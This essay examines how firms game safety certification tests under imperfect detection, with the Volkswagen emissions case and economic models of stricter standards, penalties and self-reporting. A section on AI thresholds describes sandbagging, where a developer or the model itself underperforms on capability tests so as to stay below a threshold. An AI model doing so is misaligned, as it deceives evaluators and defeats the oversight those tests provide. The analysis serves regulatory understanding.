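# Gaming of Safety Thresholds and Certification Tests When Detection Is Imperfect

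## What does it mean to game a safety threshold?

A safety threshold is a measured limit that decides whether a product may be sold or what extra duties its maker takes on. For example, a car may have to keep its exhaust emissions below a set figure in a laboratory test to win approval. Regulators can seldom observe safety directly, so they measure something that stands in for it. A company that needs approval can make its product safer, or it can game the threshold by improving the measured result without improving safety as much, or at all. Some gaming is legal, but falsification is gaming that breaks the rules by misreporting a result or tampering with whatever goes into the test.

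### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, that passed the federal emissions test but exceeded its limit many times over on the road. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which certifies new cars there, reports these figures in *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The test uses a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the car drive in place while instruments sample its exhaust. The driver follows a speed schedule that the regulator publishes in advance. The limit for these cars was 0.043 grams per kilometre of nitrogen oxides, a group of gases that harm health.

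Software can recognise a test that follows a publicly known schedule, and Volkswagen's engineers wrote engine software to do this. According to the EPA's violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software used steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running, and air pressure. When these inputs matched the test, the software ran the emission controls in full. Otherwise it cut them back, and nitrogen oxide emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit. American law calls such software a defeat device and prohibits it.

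According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the fraud began after the company's engineers started designing a diesel for tougher American standards in 2006 and concluded that they could not build one that would both meet the nitrogen-oxide limit and attract enough buyers. *The Volkswagen Emissions Scandal and the Urge for Collective Punishment* (Zycher, 2017), an opinion piece that defends the rest of the car industry, describes the drawbacks of two ways to meet the limit. A trap that soaks up the gases has to use extra fuel to clean itself, which reduces mileage and performance. Spraying a urea solution into the exhaust requires a tank, a pump and probably a new floorpan, and the car then has to go through crash certification again. Diesels had about 0.2 per cent of the American passenger-car market in 2007, so Volkswagen had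 few sales over which to spread the cost.

The evidence against the company came from outside government. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, hired West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on American roads. Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted each car with a portable analyser and drove it over motorway, city and hill routes in California (*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, 2014). They also drove one car nearly 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle. California's air regulator put two of the three cars, both Volkswagens, through the official test in its own laboratory (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015).

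| Car | Official test, laboratory (g/km) | Road, average by route (g/km) | Limit (g/km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen with nitrogen-oxide trap | 0.022 | 0.61 to 1.51 | 0.043 |
| Volkswagen with urea system | 0.016 | 0.34 to 0.82 | 0.043 |
| Another maker's car, urea system | no laboratory test | 0.05 to 0.41 | 0.043 |

Both Volkswagens passed the laboratory test by a wide margin. A faulty analyser could not explain the difference, because Thompson and colleagues had run theirs beside the laboratory's instruments during the official test, and it read 0.015 while the laboratory's instruments read 0.018.

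Volkswagen's employees then gave regulators innocent explanations for more than 18 months, until the EPA issued its notice in September 2015. In the United States, criminal penalties of $2.8 billion and civil penalties of $1.5 billion, on top of earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion, brought the total to $20 billion, or roughly $34,000 per car. Euronews (2025), reporting on the conviction of four former managers in Germany, put the fines and compensation across all countries at more than €33 billion.

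### True level, measured result, pass mark

The true level is what a car emits in ordinary use, which was about 1.5 grams per kilometre on the hill route for the Volkswagen with the trap. The measured result is what the test recorded, 0.022. The pass mark is the result a car needs for approval, 0.043. Volkswagen's software brought the measured result below the pass mark but left the true level far above it.

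The pass mark is distinct from the requirement, which is the true level that the rule exists to secure. A regulator who trusts the test can set the pass mark equal to the requirement, but one who expects makers to skew their results in their own favor may set it stricter. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022), a mathematical treatment that uses car emissions as a main example, makes the same distinction between a "baseline standard" for what the regulator wants to approve and a more stringent "operational standard" for what the test rewards most. "Threshold" is a broader term for any measured limit that triggers approval, refusal or extra duties. A stricter threshold requires more safety, which for exhaust gases means a lower number.

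Suppose a carmaker has a model that emits slightly too much carbon dioxide. It can comply honestly by fitting a more efficient engine, which lowers the measured result by lowering the true level. Or, if the test procedure allows it, it can send the lightest version of the model to the laboratory on hard tyres. This also lowers the measured result without breaking any rule, but the cars it sells emit as much as before.

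Legal gaming of this sort can weaken a standard without any fraud. An article in The Conversation, written a month after the Volkswagen story broke, cites ICCT figures showing that the gap between official and actual carbon dioxide emissions for new European cars grew from 8 per cent in 2001 to 40 per cent in 2014. Some of that gap may not be due to gaming, since a test can become less representative of how people drive. The article calls the gaming "smart cheating" and notes that it is legal. Fines cannot deter conduct that the rules permit, so a regulator's only remedy is to rewrite the test.

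Courts are still deciding where legal gaming ends and falsification begins. On 10 July 2026 the High Court in London ruled on about 1.6 million emissions claims against most of the big carmakers. Lady Justice Cockerill rejected the claimants' argument that emissions should barely differ in and out of the test. She held that claimants must prove an intentional or impermissible purpose of making the car run differently when it recognises the test cycle. By that standard, she found no prohibited device in the sampled Fords, Renaults and Nissans, but did find them in various Mercedes and Peugeot-Citroën vehicles. Mondaq's *Dieselgate England* predicts appeals. A wider definition of a prohibited device could move some cars from legal gaming to falsification, even though the cars themselves had not changed.

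### Why regulators catch only some of it

The detection probability is the chance that a regulator finds a falsified result and punishes it. For Volkswagen's kind of fraud, it was well below one for years, partly because audits were limited. Carmakers run most certification tests at their own facilities. According to a description quoted by Perez-Richet and Skreta, the EPA audits the data and retests some of the vehicles. A week after accusing Volkswagen of using a defeat device, the agency announced that it would add screening for such devices to its oversight programmes. The study that exposed the company received about $69,000, compared with a proposed budget of about $194,000, according to conference slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). It covered three cars, two of them Volkswagens. The Conversation's article calls that luck, which seems fair.

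Tests only resemble real use, which complicates even a good audit. Zycher points out that a car can emit more on the road than in the laboratory even when every control works as designed, because no schedule of speeds captures all the ways people drive. The third car in the table stayed near the limit on most routes but emitted about ten times the limit on the hill route. Thompson and colleagues suggested that the Volkswagen with the urea system might have too small a catalyst, or might be saving urea so that owners could refill the tank less often. They did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they took the good laboratory results as further confirmation that both Volkswagens were working as intended, when the fraud had produced those results.

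A regulator who treated every such gap as fraud would catch more cheats but also punish honest makers. The false-alarm rate, the chance that an audit finds an honest party to have cheated, limits how aggressively anyone can act on a suspicious measurement.

Volkswagen also had evidence that regulators lacked, since it had the code and they had tailpipe readings. According to the Justice Department, employees answered increasingly specific questions with data and presentations that pointed to mechanical faults. In 2014 the company made the software better at recognising a test by having it read the steering wheel's angle, and sent the change to existing cars, presented as an update to improve durability and emissions. It also destroyed documents, for which it agreed to plead guilty to obstruction of justice.

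### When cheating pays

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of how imperfect detection shapes behaviour in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). An offender compares the gain from an offence with the penalty, discounted by the chance of having to pay it. Write *G* for the gain, *p* for the detection probability and *F* for the penalty. For a company that cares only about the average outcome in money, cheating pays when

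*G* > *p* × *F*.

The product on the right is the expected sanction. Becker's own version also allows for offenders who like or dislike risk, which changes how they weigh the gain against the sanction but not the basic logic.

Suppose honest compliance costs a maker $100 million more than falsifying the test, the penalty for fraud is $500 million, and the probability of detection is 25 per cent. The expected penalty is then $125 million, so honesty is cheaper by $25 million. If the regulator tightens the limit so that honest compliance costs $150 million more than fraud, cheating becomes cheaper by $25 million, even though enforcement hasn't changed. To make honesty cheaper again at the new limit, the regulator would need to raise the detection probability above 30 per cent or the penalty above $600 million.

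Deterrence depends on the penalty a company expects when it decides whether to cheat. Volkswagen's bill of $34,000 a car looks large enough to deter almost anyone. If the software was worth $3,000 a car to the company (an invented figure, for scale), the fraud paid only if the chance of that bill was under about 9 per cent. But the engineers who made the choice around 2006 had no bill of that size to go by. They may have thought discovery very unlikely, expected a much smaller fine, or never done the sum.

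### Thresholds for AI

Governments and AI companies now apply three kinds of measured limits to AI models. A training-compute threshold attaches duties to any model trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, for instance at breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, at which a company or a law requires extra safeguards. A safety-score threshold is the score a model must reach on a test of good conduct, such as how reliably it refuses harmful requests, before it is released.

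A high safety score benefits the developer, so gaming it means making the model look better behaved than it is. With a capability threshold, extra safeguards apply once the model scores high enough, so the developer is tempted to make the model look weaker than it is. A stricter threshold is one that permits less capability before those safeguards apply. Deliberate underperformance on a capability test is called sandbagging, whether the developer arranges it or the model does it on its own. A false low score may well be easier to produce than a false high one. Volkswagen had to fit emission controls that worked during the test, whereas a model can get a low score just by answering wrongly.

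Tightening a safety threshold has two opposing effects, whatever the product. Companies that stay honest have to make their products safer, but some companies start cheating because complying now costs more than the expected sanction. The safety delivered to the public is the average true safety level of all approved products, including those whose makers cheated. If enough companies switch to cheating, or if those that switch abandon expensive controls they used to run, the stricter threshold backfires by lowering the safety delivered. When does tightening a threshold help, and when does it backfire?

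## When does a stricter standard reduce safety?

A small model can show when the extra effort of honest firms outweighs other firms' switch to cheating. Suppose certification is worth *V* to every firm in a market. An honest firm has to raise its product's true safety to the requirement, *s*, at a cost of θ per unit of safety, so honest compliance costs θ*s*. Firms differ in θ because some have better engineers or a product that was easier to make safe. The regulator sets the pass mark equal to the requirement.

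A firm can also falsify its result. That costs *g* upfront, to pay whoever writes the software or doctors the sample. On top of that comes the expected sanction, the detection probability *p* times the penalty *F*. The penalty is a lump sum, the same for a product that just misses the requirement as for one with no safety at all. The full expected cost of cheating is

*E* = *g* + *pF*.

A firm earns *V* − θ*s* if it complies, *V* − *E* if it cheats, and nothing if it leaves the market. When *E* is below *V*, cheating earns more than leaving, so every firm stays. The firms that comply are those for which θ*s* is at most *E*, which means θ is at or below a cutoff of *E*/*s*.

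Apart from *g*, this is Becker's rule, which Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, applies to a firm that has to install equipment. Heyes takes the cost of complying as given, but here it grows with *s*, so we can examine the effect of tightening the standard.

The model also assumes that anyone who cheats invests nothing in safety. This is the most profitable way to cheat when the penalty is a lump sum, because the fine doesn't increase with the size of the shortfall.

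Write *H*(*x*) for the share of firms whose θ is at most *x*. Honest firms deliver *s* and cheats deliver zero, so the average across all certified products is

safety delivered = *s* × *H*(*E*/*s*).

A stricter requirement raises the first factor. It also lowers the cutoff, and with it the second.

### A worked example

Let θ be spread evenly between 1 and 3, so the firm with the highest costs pays three times as much for safety as the firm with the lowest. Certification is worth 30, falsifying costs 2 and the penalty is 100. The expected cost of cheating is 2 + 10 = 12 at a detection probability of 0.10, 24 at 0.22 and 36 at 0.34.

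| Requirement | *p* = 0.10: honest share | Safety delivered | *p* = 0.22: honest share | Safety delivered | *p* = 0.34: firms still in the market | Safety delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 4 | 100% | 4 | 100% | 4 |
| 6 | 50% | 3 | 100% | 6 | 100% | 6 |
| 8 | 25% | 2 | 100% | 8 | 100% | 8 |
| 12 | 0% | 0 | 50% | 6 | 75% | 12 |

When detection is weak, raising the requirement from 4 to 8 halves the safety delivered. At 8, complying honestly still costs less than cheating only for firms with θ below 1.5, which make up a quarter of the market. If the regulator catches 22 per cent of cheats, the same increase doubles the safety delivered.

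At a detection probability of 0.34, cheating costs a firm more than certification is worth, so no firm cheats, and those that cannot afford to comply leave the market. When the requirement is 12, the quarter of firms with θ above 2.5 leave, and every product still on sale has a true level of 12.

Cheating stops being profitable altogether once the detection probability *p* passes 0.28, and safety delivered rises abruptly at that point. With a requirement of 15, just under half the firms are honest at *p* = 0.27, and safety delivered is 7. At *p* = 0.29 it is 15, because the cheating firms have left the market, along with half the products. Safety delivered is an average over the products still on sale, so it excludes whatever customers use in place of the withdrawn ones. If they keep using older, more dangerous products, the real gain is smaller than the jump from 7 to 15.

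The regulator would see no problem in its files at any requirement. With detection at 0.10, every firm passes, and as the standard tightens, the average measured result rises from 4 to 6 to 8 while the true average falls from 4 to 3 to 2.

Official compliance records have been badly wrong. In 1979, US government auditors examined factories and other sources of air pollution that officials had listed as compliant. *Making Things Stick* (Heyes 1998) reports that only 3 per cent of them were. *Monitoring and Enforcement of Environmental Policy* (Cohen 1998) gives a figure of 22 per cent (200 out of 921) from a study of the same year. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but even the higher one means that most of the sources listed as compliant were breaking the rules. Some may have done so through ignorance or poor maintenance, and the records can be wrong without anyone falsifying them, because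 an agency usually lists a source as compliant unless it has shown otherwise. Heyes points out that cutting back inspections would therefore tend to raise the published compliance rate.

### The backfire condition

How general is the fall from 4 to 2? Differentiating safety delivered with respect to *s* gives

*H*(*x*) − *x* × *h*(*x*), with *x* = *E*/*s*,

where *h* is the density of firms at a given cost, or how thickly they cluster there. Tightening backfires when this expression is negative, which happens when

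*x* × *h*(*x*) / *H*(*x*) > 1.

The left side is the elasticity of *H* at the cutoff, the percentage change in the honest share for each 1 per cent change in the cutoff. Raising the requirement by 1 per cent makes each firm that stays honest 1 per cent safer and lowers the cutoff by about 1 per cent. If more than 1 per cent of the honest firms switch to cheating as a result, overall safety falls.

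In the worked example, at a requirement of 6 and a detection probability of 0.10, the cutoff is 2 and half the firms are honest. Raising the requirement to 6.06 lowers the cutoff to 1.98 and the honest share to 49 per cent. Each remaining honest firm is 1 per cent safer, but there are 2 per cent fewer of them. The elasticity is 2, so the stricter requirement reduces overall safety. Below a requirement of 4, every firm complies and a small change in the cutoff doesn't alter that, so the elasticity is zero and safety rises in proportion to the requirement.

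Other spreads of costs give different answers, even with the same weak enforcement. The next table keeps *E* at 12 throughout.

| How θ varies between firms | Requirement 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly from 1 to 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Evenly from 0 to 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| From 0 to 3, half the firms below 0.75 | 4 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| 60% of firms at 1, 40% at 3 | 4 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 7.2 |

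When costs are spread evenly from zero upward, the elasticity is exactly 1 and the two effects cancel, so average safety stays at 4 however strict the rule. But a stricter rule concentrates that safety in fewer products. At a requirement of 4, every product has a true level of 4, while at 12, a third have a true level of 12 and the rest have zero.

In the third row, safety costs many firms almost nothing. (The exact formula is *H*(*x*) = √(*x*/3), with an elasticity of one half.) Few firms are near the cutoff compared with those well below it, so tightening the standard drives out few firms and the safety delivered rises.

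The last row has two kinds of firm. The high-cost firms comply up to a requirement of 4 and cheat above it, so a small tightening lowers safety delivered from 4 to just over 2.4. The low-cost firms comply up to 12. Once the requirement passes about 6.7, their extra safety more than makes up for the loss, and at 12 the market delivers 7.2. A regulator who gave up after a small tightening failed would miss this gain. Above 12 the low-cost firms cheat too, and safety delivered falls to zero.

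If safety costs every firm something and cheating costs less than certification is worth, raising the requirement will eventually cause a collapse of that sort. Suppose the firm with the lowest safety costs has a θ of 1. Any requirement above *E* then costs every firm more than cheating does. How early the collapse starts depends on how similar the firms are. If they all had a θ of 2, a requirement of 6 would produce a safety level of 6, but a requirement of 6.1 would produce no safety at all. Industries in which everyone buys similar parts from the same few suppliers are probably closer to that case than to one in which safety is almost free for some firms.

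### What the cheats leave in place

Real cheats seldom strip out everything. Suppose every firm builds a safety level of 2 whatever the law requires, because customers or insurers would notice anything less. Honest compliance then costs a firm only θ(*s* − 2) more than cheating, and safety delivered becomes

2 + (*s* − 2) × *H*(*E*/(*s* − 2)).

This is the original formula with everything moved up by 2. In the first worked example, with detection at 0.10, requirements of 4, 6, 8 and 10 now produce safety levels of 4, 6, 5 and 4. Backfire begins at 6 instead of 4 and is milder, because the safety delivered cannot fall below 2. The condition for backfire has the same form as before.

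A stricter standard can reduce safety because firms that break it may behave worse than the old rule allowed. Used engine oil is an example. According to Cohen, a 1998 economic study by Sigman estimated that banning its legal disposal and requiring reuse or recycling instead would significantly increase illegal dumping. Dumping is more hazardous than the legal disposal it would replace.

A stricter standard can also reduce safety by leading firms to spend more on contesting fines. Heyes describes a 1989 model by Kambhu in which a firm in breach pays a fine in proportion to its shortfall, but can spend money to contest it. A tighter standard enlarges the shortfall of a firm already in breach, so the firm hires better lawyers, who reduce the share of the fine it ends up paying. Each unit of clean-up then saves the firm less, so it cleans up less. In Kambhu's model, tightening always makes violators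 pollute more. Heyes attributes this result to the particular penalty Kambhu chose; with other penalties, the effect may only reduce the improvement from tightening. The effect adds to the harm in the base model, where firms lower safety only by switching from honesty to cheating.

### Firms that comply when cheating would pay

A study of American pulp and paper mills between 1982 and 1985 found average compliance with pollution law of 75 per cent. The model assumes that every firm weighs the cost of compliance against the expected penalty, so it predicts that American pollution law of the 1980s and 1990s would fail outright. Cohen reports that the EPA's median administrative fine in 1995 was between $5,000 and $10,000, and that government monitoring was often quite limited. Cohen's survey collects possible reasons why firms complied anyway. Managers may overestimate the chance of an inspection,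 or fear that one violation will put them on a list for closer scrutiny. Customers and investors may punish a firm even when the agency barely fines it. Some managers think they ought to obey the law.

These motives can cancel a backfire. Let a share *m* of firms comply whatever the arithmetic, while the rest behave as in the model. Safety delivered becomes

*s* × [*m* + (1 − *m*) × *H*(*E*/*s*)].

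If θ is spread evenly from 1 to 3 and *E* is 12, the break-even share of honest firms is one third. When a third of firms are honest regardless of enforcement, requirements of 4, 6 and 8 all produce an average safety level of 4. When half are, the same requirements produce averages of 4, 4.5 and 5, so a stricter standard raises safety despite the weak enforcement.

So the share of firms that would comply anyway may matter as much as the detection probability. It is also very hard to measure, because the usual evidence is a high official compliance rate, which falsification also produces. The 1979 audit is a reason not to rely on the 75 per cent figure. *m* is also unlikely to stay fixed as rules tighten. A manager who would never cheat to save a little might reconsider when compliance threatens the firm, or when competitors are visibly getting away with cheating.

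### Matching the standard to the enforcement

If enforcement is weak and the regulator cannot strengthen it, the model implies that the regulator should require less. With θ spread evenly from 1 to 3, the safety delivered is highest when the requirement is *E*/3, the strictest level that the firm with the highest compliance cost will still meet honestly. This requirement is 4 when detection is 0.10, 6 when it is 0.16 and 8 when it is 0.22.

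In 1979, W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser published what Heyes calls the classic analysis of firms jumping between compliance and non-compliance. According to Jones (1989), in *Standard setting with incomplete enforcement revisited*, they recommended that an agency without the resources to enforce fully should, in most circumstances, choose a less stringent standard than it would if it could make everyone comply. Jones shows that this recommendation depends on the lump-sum penalties in their model. For the penalties in the American environmental statutes of the 1980s, she concludes the opposite, that agencies short of resources should set stricter standards to compensate.

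Even with lump-sum penalties, a uniform requirement low enough to keep the highest-cost firms from cheating means losing safety that the lowest-cost firms would provide. At a requirement of 4, the firm with a θ of 1 spends 4 on safety, though it would have spent up to 12 before cheating became attractive. In the market where 60 per cent of firms have a θ of 1, average safety is 7.2 under a requirement of 12 and only 4 under a requirement of 4, even though 40 per cent of firms cheat under the stricter rule. Whether to maximise the average depends on the kind of harm. Exhaust gases from many cars mix in the same air, so the average is a fair guide. For a product that can kill many people in a single failure, it would be reckless to accept no safety at all in 40 per cent of the market for a higher average.

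A regulator who knows which firms find compliance expensive can also audit those firms more. *Incomplete enforcement with endogenous regulatory choice* (Garvie and Keeler, 1994) models an agency with a fixed budget that tries to minimise pollution above the legal limit. In most circumstances, the agency puts more effort into firms with higher clean-up costs. In the worked example, keeping a firm honest at a requirement of 6 means raising the expected cost of cheating to 6θ, which takes a detection probability of 0.04 for the firm with the lowest costs and 0.16 for the firm with the highest. The average across the market is still 0.10, but that much detection delivers 6 when targeted by cost, compared with 3 when spread evenly. However, a firm's costs are mostly private, and a firm that knew the policy would want to appear to have low costs.

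### How fast enforcement has to grow

A government that does want a stricter standard needs to know what it will have to spend. Giovanni Immordino and Marco Pagano choose the standard and the enforcement budget together in *Legal Standards, Enforcement and Corruption* (2003). In their model, customers cannot see a product's quality, so without a rule every firm would sell the worst. The government sets a minimum quality *s* and spends *e* on inspection, which catches a violator with probability *p*(*e*). The penalty has a ceiling, *l*, because a firm cannot pay more than it has. Firms obey only if

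*c*(*s*) ≤ *p*(*e*) × *l*,

where *c*(*s*) is the cost of producing at the standard. This is the base model's compliance rule with identical firms and no *g*. The government spends just enough to make the two sides equal.

*Design and Enforcement of Legal Standards* (Immordino and Pagano, 2003), an earlier version of the paper, proves that the necessary budget then rises faster than the standard. Each extra unit of quality costs firms more than the last, which increases the temptation to violate the standard, while each extra unit of inspection spending catches fewer additional violators. If, for illustration, detection rises with the square root of spending, doubling the standard to 8 in the worked example would take nearly five times the budget, because detection must rise from 0.10 to 0.22.

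Because enforcement uses resources, the best standard in this model is lower than the one a government would choose if it could observe quality for free. The best standard rises with the maximum penalty. A richer country can afford a stricter standard, at least where money for inspection is what limits it. If inspection has a large fixed cost, a poor country may do best with no standard at all. Enforcement costs can be substantial. Heyes cites a 1986 study of American coastal waters which estimated that preventing one more gallon of spilled oil cost $5.50, including $1.52 for extra Coast Guard patrols. A target that ignored the cost of patrols would be too strict.

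Corrupt inspectors lower the best standard further. Immordino and Pagano suppose that an inspector can threaten to report even an honest firm, which will pay a bribe of up to a fraction α of the penalty to avoid having to clear its name. A cheat will pay up to the whole penalty. The incentive to be honest is therefore only the expected difference between the two bribes, (1 − α) × *p*(*e*) × *l*. (Honest mistakes by auditors weaken this incentive in the same way.) If α is one half, a detection probability of 0.22 in the worked example deters cheating about as well as 0.11 would with honest inspectors. *Setting Standards for Credible Compliance and Law Enforcement* also ties the standard to enforcers' behaviour, and concludes that when the law fixes the fine, adjusting the standard can partly substitute for adjusting the fine.

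Immordino and Pagano check their predictions against survey-based measures of environmental regulation in up to 70 countries. Stricter regulation is associated with higher income and less corruption, as they would expect if governments pursue the public interest. When they use statistical methods to separate cause from effect, the link with corruption remains but the link with income is no longer distinguishable from zero. They concede that these patterns could instead arise because rich countries care more about the environment and producers in corrupt countries lobby successfully for weak rules. The main index also combines the strictness of regulation with the consistency of its enforcement, so a high score does not necessarily mean that the standard is strict.

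The comparison does not test whether a stricter standard can backfire, because in Immordino and Pagano's model the government always pays for enough inspection to prevent cheating. A stricter standard backfires when a legislature imposes it without changing the inspection budget. Because the firms in the model are identical, quality would then drop to the minimum at once.

### When the weak rule does the harm

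*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) reaches what sounds like the opposite conclusion. In its model, a developer makes a general-purpose AI model with some level of safety. A second firm then adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening, and can make it safer. The two firms share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. The regulator can set a minimum safety level for either firm or both, and neither firm can cheat.

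A hypothetical example shows how a weak minimum can reduce safety here. Suppose each unit of final safety brings in revenue of 4, which the two firms split equally, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With no rule, each firm adds 1, so the product has a safety of 2 and each firm makes a profit of 3. The developer contributes because the specialist would still add only 1 if the developer added nothing.

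Now the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach 1.6. The developer can stop spending on safety because the specialist must reach 1.6 alone. The developer's profit rises to 3.2, the specialist's falls to 0.64, and the product's safety drops from 2 to 1.6. Any minimum between 1.5 and 2 has this effect. A minimum slightly above 2 raises safety, and combining the 1.6 minimum with a minimum of 1 for the developer brings the product back to 2.

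Laufer and colleagues prove that such a range exists under broad conditions, namely that without regulation the developer would have invested something in safety and the specialist would have made a profit. In one of their examples, with a single developer and three specialists, a minimum of 1.2 applied only to the specialists reduces safety in two of the three fields. Adding a minimum of 0.8 for the developer prevents this.

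In the base model, safety falls because firms fake compliance with a rule that is too strict for its enforcement. In Laufer and colleagues' model, it falls even though every firm complies, because a lax rule on one firm gives another a reason to stop making an effort on safety. The first problem calls for a looser rule and the second for a stricter one, so a regulator who sees safety drop after introducing a rule needs to find out whether firms are really meeting it before changing it.

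The two problems could also occur together, although Laufer and colleagues do not model that case. Once the developer has withdrawn, the specialist's spending on safety rises from 1 to 2.56. If the specialist could fake the result without customers noticing, an expected cost of 2 for cheating would no longer deter it.

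## How do the size and shape of the penalty change the answer?

The backfire in the base model depends on a lump-sum fine, which stays the same however strict the rule becomes. A graded penalty grows with the shortfall, so tightening the rule also raises the penalty for cheating.

Keep the same firms, with θ spread evenly from 1 to 3, and drop *g*, the upfront cost of cheating. The regulator now fines a cheat *f* for every unit by which true safety falls short of the requirement, and the expected fine *pf* is 2 per unit. (With a detection probability of 0.10, that means a fine of 20 per unit.) A firm that provides a true level of *a* expects to pay

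θ*a* + 2(*s* − *a*).

Each unit of safety costs the firm θ and saves it 2, so whatever the requirement, a firm complies in full if θ is below 2 and provides no safety if θ is above 2. Half the firms are always honest, so the safety delivered is half the requirement. The first row below repeats the base model with weak detection, for comparison.

| Expected cost of cheating | Requirement 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
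|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 for any shortfall | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 per unit of shortfall | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 per unit, but never more than 12 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The backfire disappears with the uncapped graded fine. But at a requirement of 4, the lump sum produces twice as much safety, because a firm with no safety expects a graded fine of only 8. At 6, the two penalties cost such a firm the same amount and produce equal safety. Above 6, the graded fine is larger, so part of its success there comes from its size.

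A cap of 12 on the penalty removes that advantage. Once the requirement passes 6, the penalty for a firm that provides nothing stops rising as the rule tightens. The cutoff for honesty is then 12/*s* again, and the backfire returns in full.

In this market, a regulator who can't expect to impose more than 12 should charge the full 12 for any shortfall. The capped graded fine never does better than the lump sum and does worse at 4. Everyone who cheats provides nothing under either penalty, so a lower fine for small shortfalls gains nothing.

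### Firms that fall partly short

Grading becomes more useful if each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. Suppose all firms are alike and a true safety level of *a* costs *a*²/4, so a level of 4 costs 4 and a level of 8 costs 16.

| Expected cost of cheating | Requirement 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 for any shortfall | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 per unit of shortfall | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
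| A quarter of the shortfall squared | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The lump sum produces the most safety at a requirement of 6 and none at 8, where complying honestly would cost a firm 16. Under the flat rate of 2 per unit, a firm adds safety up to a level of 4, beyond which the next unit would cost more than 2, and pays the expected fine on the remaining shortfall. Requiring more than 4 only raises its fines. Under the squared penalty, a stricter requirement increases the shortfall, which raises the charge on its last unit. The firm adds half a unit of safety for each extra unit required, so a regulator who wants a true level of 4 must require 8.

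Under the squared penalty, a stricter standard makes up for weak enforcement, which illustrates Jones's objection to Viscusi and Zeckhauser's advice. *Regulatory compliance with nonlinear penalties* explores whether changing only the penalty's shape, not its total size, can make partly compliant firms respond in the right direction to a tighter standard. In the table, at a requirement of 8, both graded penalties would charge 16 for providing nothing, and the firm provides 4 under either one. When the requirement rises, the firm provides more only under the squared penalty.

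The answer depends on the shape of the expected penalty, which can differ from the shape of the penalty set by statute. Keeler (1990), in *Marketable Pollution Permits with Incomplete Enforcement*, credits Jones with the point that detection probably becomes more likely as a violation grows. If so, the expected penalty rises with the size of the violation even when the fine is fixed. Keeler also finds a truly fixed penalty hard to reconcile with experience, because firms rarely ignore a standard completely where regulators make any effort to enforce it.

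Actual fines combine a part that depends on the seriousness of the violation with a part that does not. *To Comply or Not To Comply?* (Arguedas 2008) cites EPA examples of water-pollution penalties in which the second part ranged from nearly 3 to almost 84 per cent of the total. According to Keeler, one component of the EPA's fines equals the firm's economic gain from non-compliance. This component grows more slowly as the shortfall increases, because the last units of safety cost the most. In the example above, a firm that stops at 6 instead of 8 saves 7, while one that drops from 2 to 0 saves only 1 more.

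A fine that only takes back the gain can't deter by itself, because the firm keeps the gain whenever it isn't caught. The usual correction is to divide the fine by the probability of detection. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) applies this to the harm done rather than the gain. If an offence does $1,000 of harm and the authorities catch one offender in four, the fine should be $4,000.

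### When firms report their own violations

In many pollution programmes, firms measure their own emissions and sometimes admit to exceeding the limit. Harford (1987), in *Self-Reporting of Pollution and the Firm's Behavior under Imperfectly Enforceable Regulations*, models a firm that chooses both how much to emit and how much to report. It pays a fine on the excess it reports. If the regulator discovers that it emitted more, it pays the fine on the hidden part as well, plus a separate penalty for under-reporting. Harford shows that a firm which admits to some excess and hides the rest cuts its emissions until

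marginal cost of control = *p* × (fine rate at the actual excess) + (1 − *p*) × (fine rate at the reported excess).

If the fine is the same for every unit, the two rates are equal and *p* drops out. The firm's emissions then don't depend on the standard, the chance that the regulator discovers under-reporting, or the penalty for it.

For example, suppose a firm would emit 10 tonnes without regulation, and the cost of cutting another tonne rises steadily, reaching 2 when emissions are down to 6 tonnes and 3 when they are down to 4. The limit is 1 tonne, the fine is 2 per tonne over it, and under-reporting, if discovered, brings a further penalty of twice the square of the tonnes hidden. The firm emits 6 tonnes, because cutting further would cost more than the fine. If the regulator discovers hidden emissions a quarter of the time, the firm reports 4.5 tonnes and hides 1.5. If the regulator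 discovers them half the time, the firm hides only 0.5 tonnes but still emits 6, so more auditing makes its reports more accurate without reducing emissions.

Raising the fine on emissions reduces them but encourages firms to underreport what they emit. With a fine of 3 per tonne and the lower detection probability, the firm emits 4 tonnes and hides 2.25 of them. American law in the 1980s did little to offset this incentive. Harford notes that the clean air and clean water statutes allowed fines of up to $25,000 a day for breaking a standard but only $10,000 for falsifying records, although both could lead to prison.

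If the fine rate rises with the excess, stricter policing of firms' reports normally reduces emissions too. Harford found an exception when the chance of discovery depends heavily on how much the firm hides. A stiffer penalty for lying then leads the firm to report more of its excess, so the rest is less likely to be discovered, and the average fine rate the firm faces can fall.

These results apply only to firms that admit to some excess. In a certification scheme, a maker that admits to missing the pass mark doesn't get its certificate, so a maker that cheats reports a pass and hides the whole shortfall. Harford's model also covers this case, where the detection probability again affects true safety.

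### Choosing the standard, the inspections and the fine together

So far the regulator has taken the penalty as given. Arguedas lets it choose the standard, the frequency of inspection and the shape of the fine, subject to a legal maximum, when inspecting firms and collecting fines cost money. She concludes that the regulator should charge a flat rate per unit at the highest level the law allows, and set a standard that the firm will meet.

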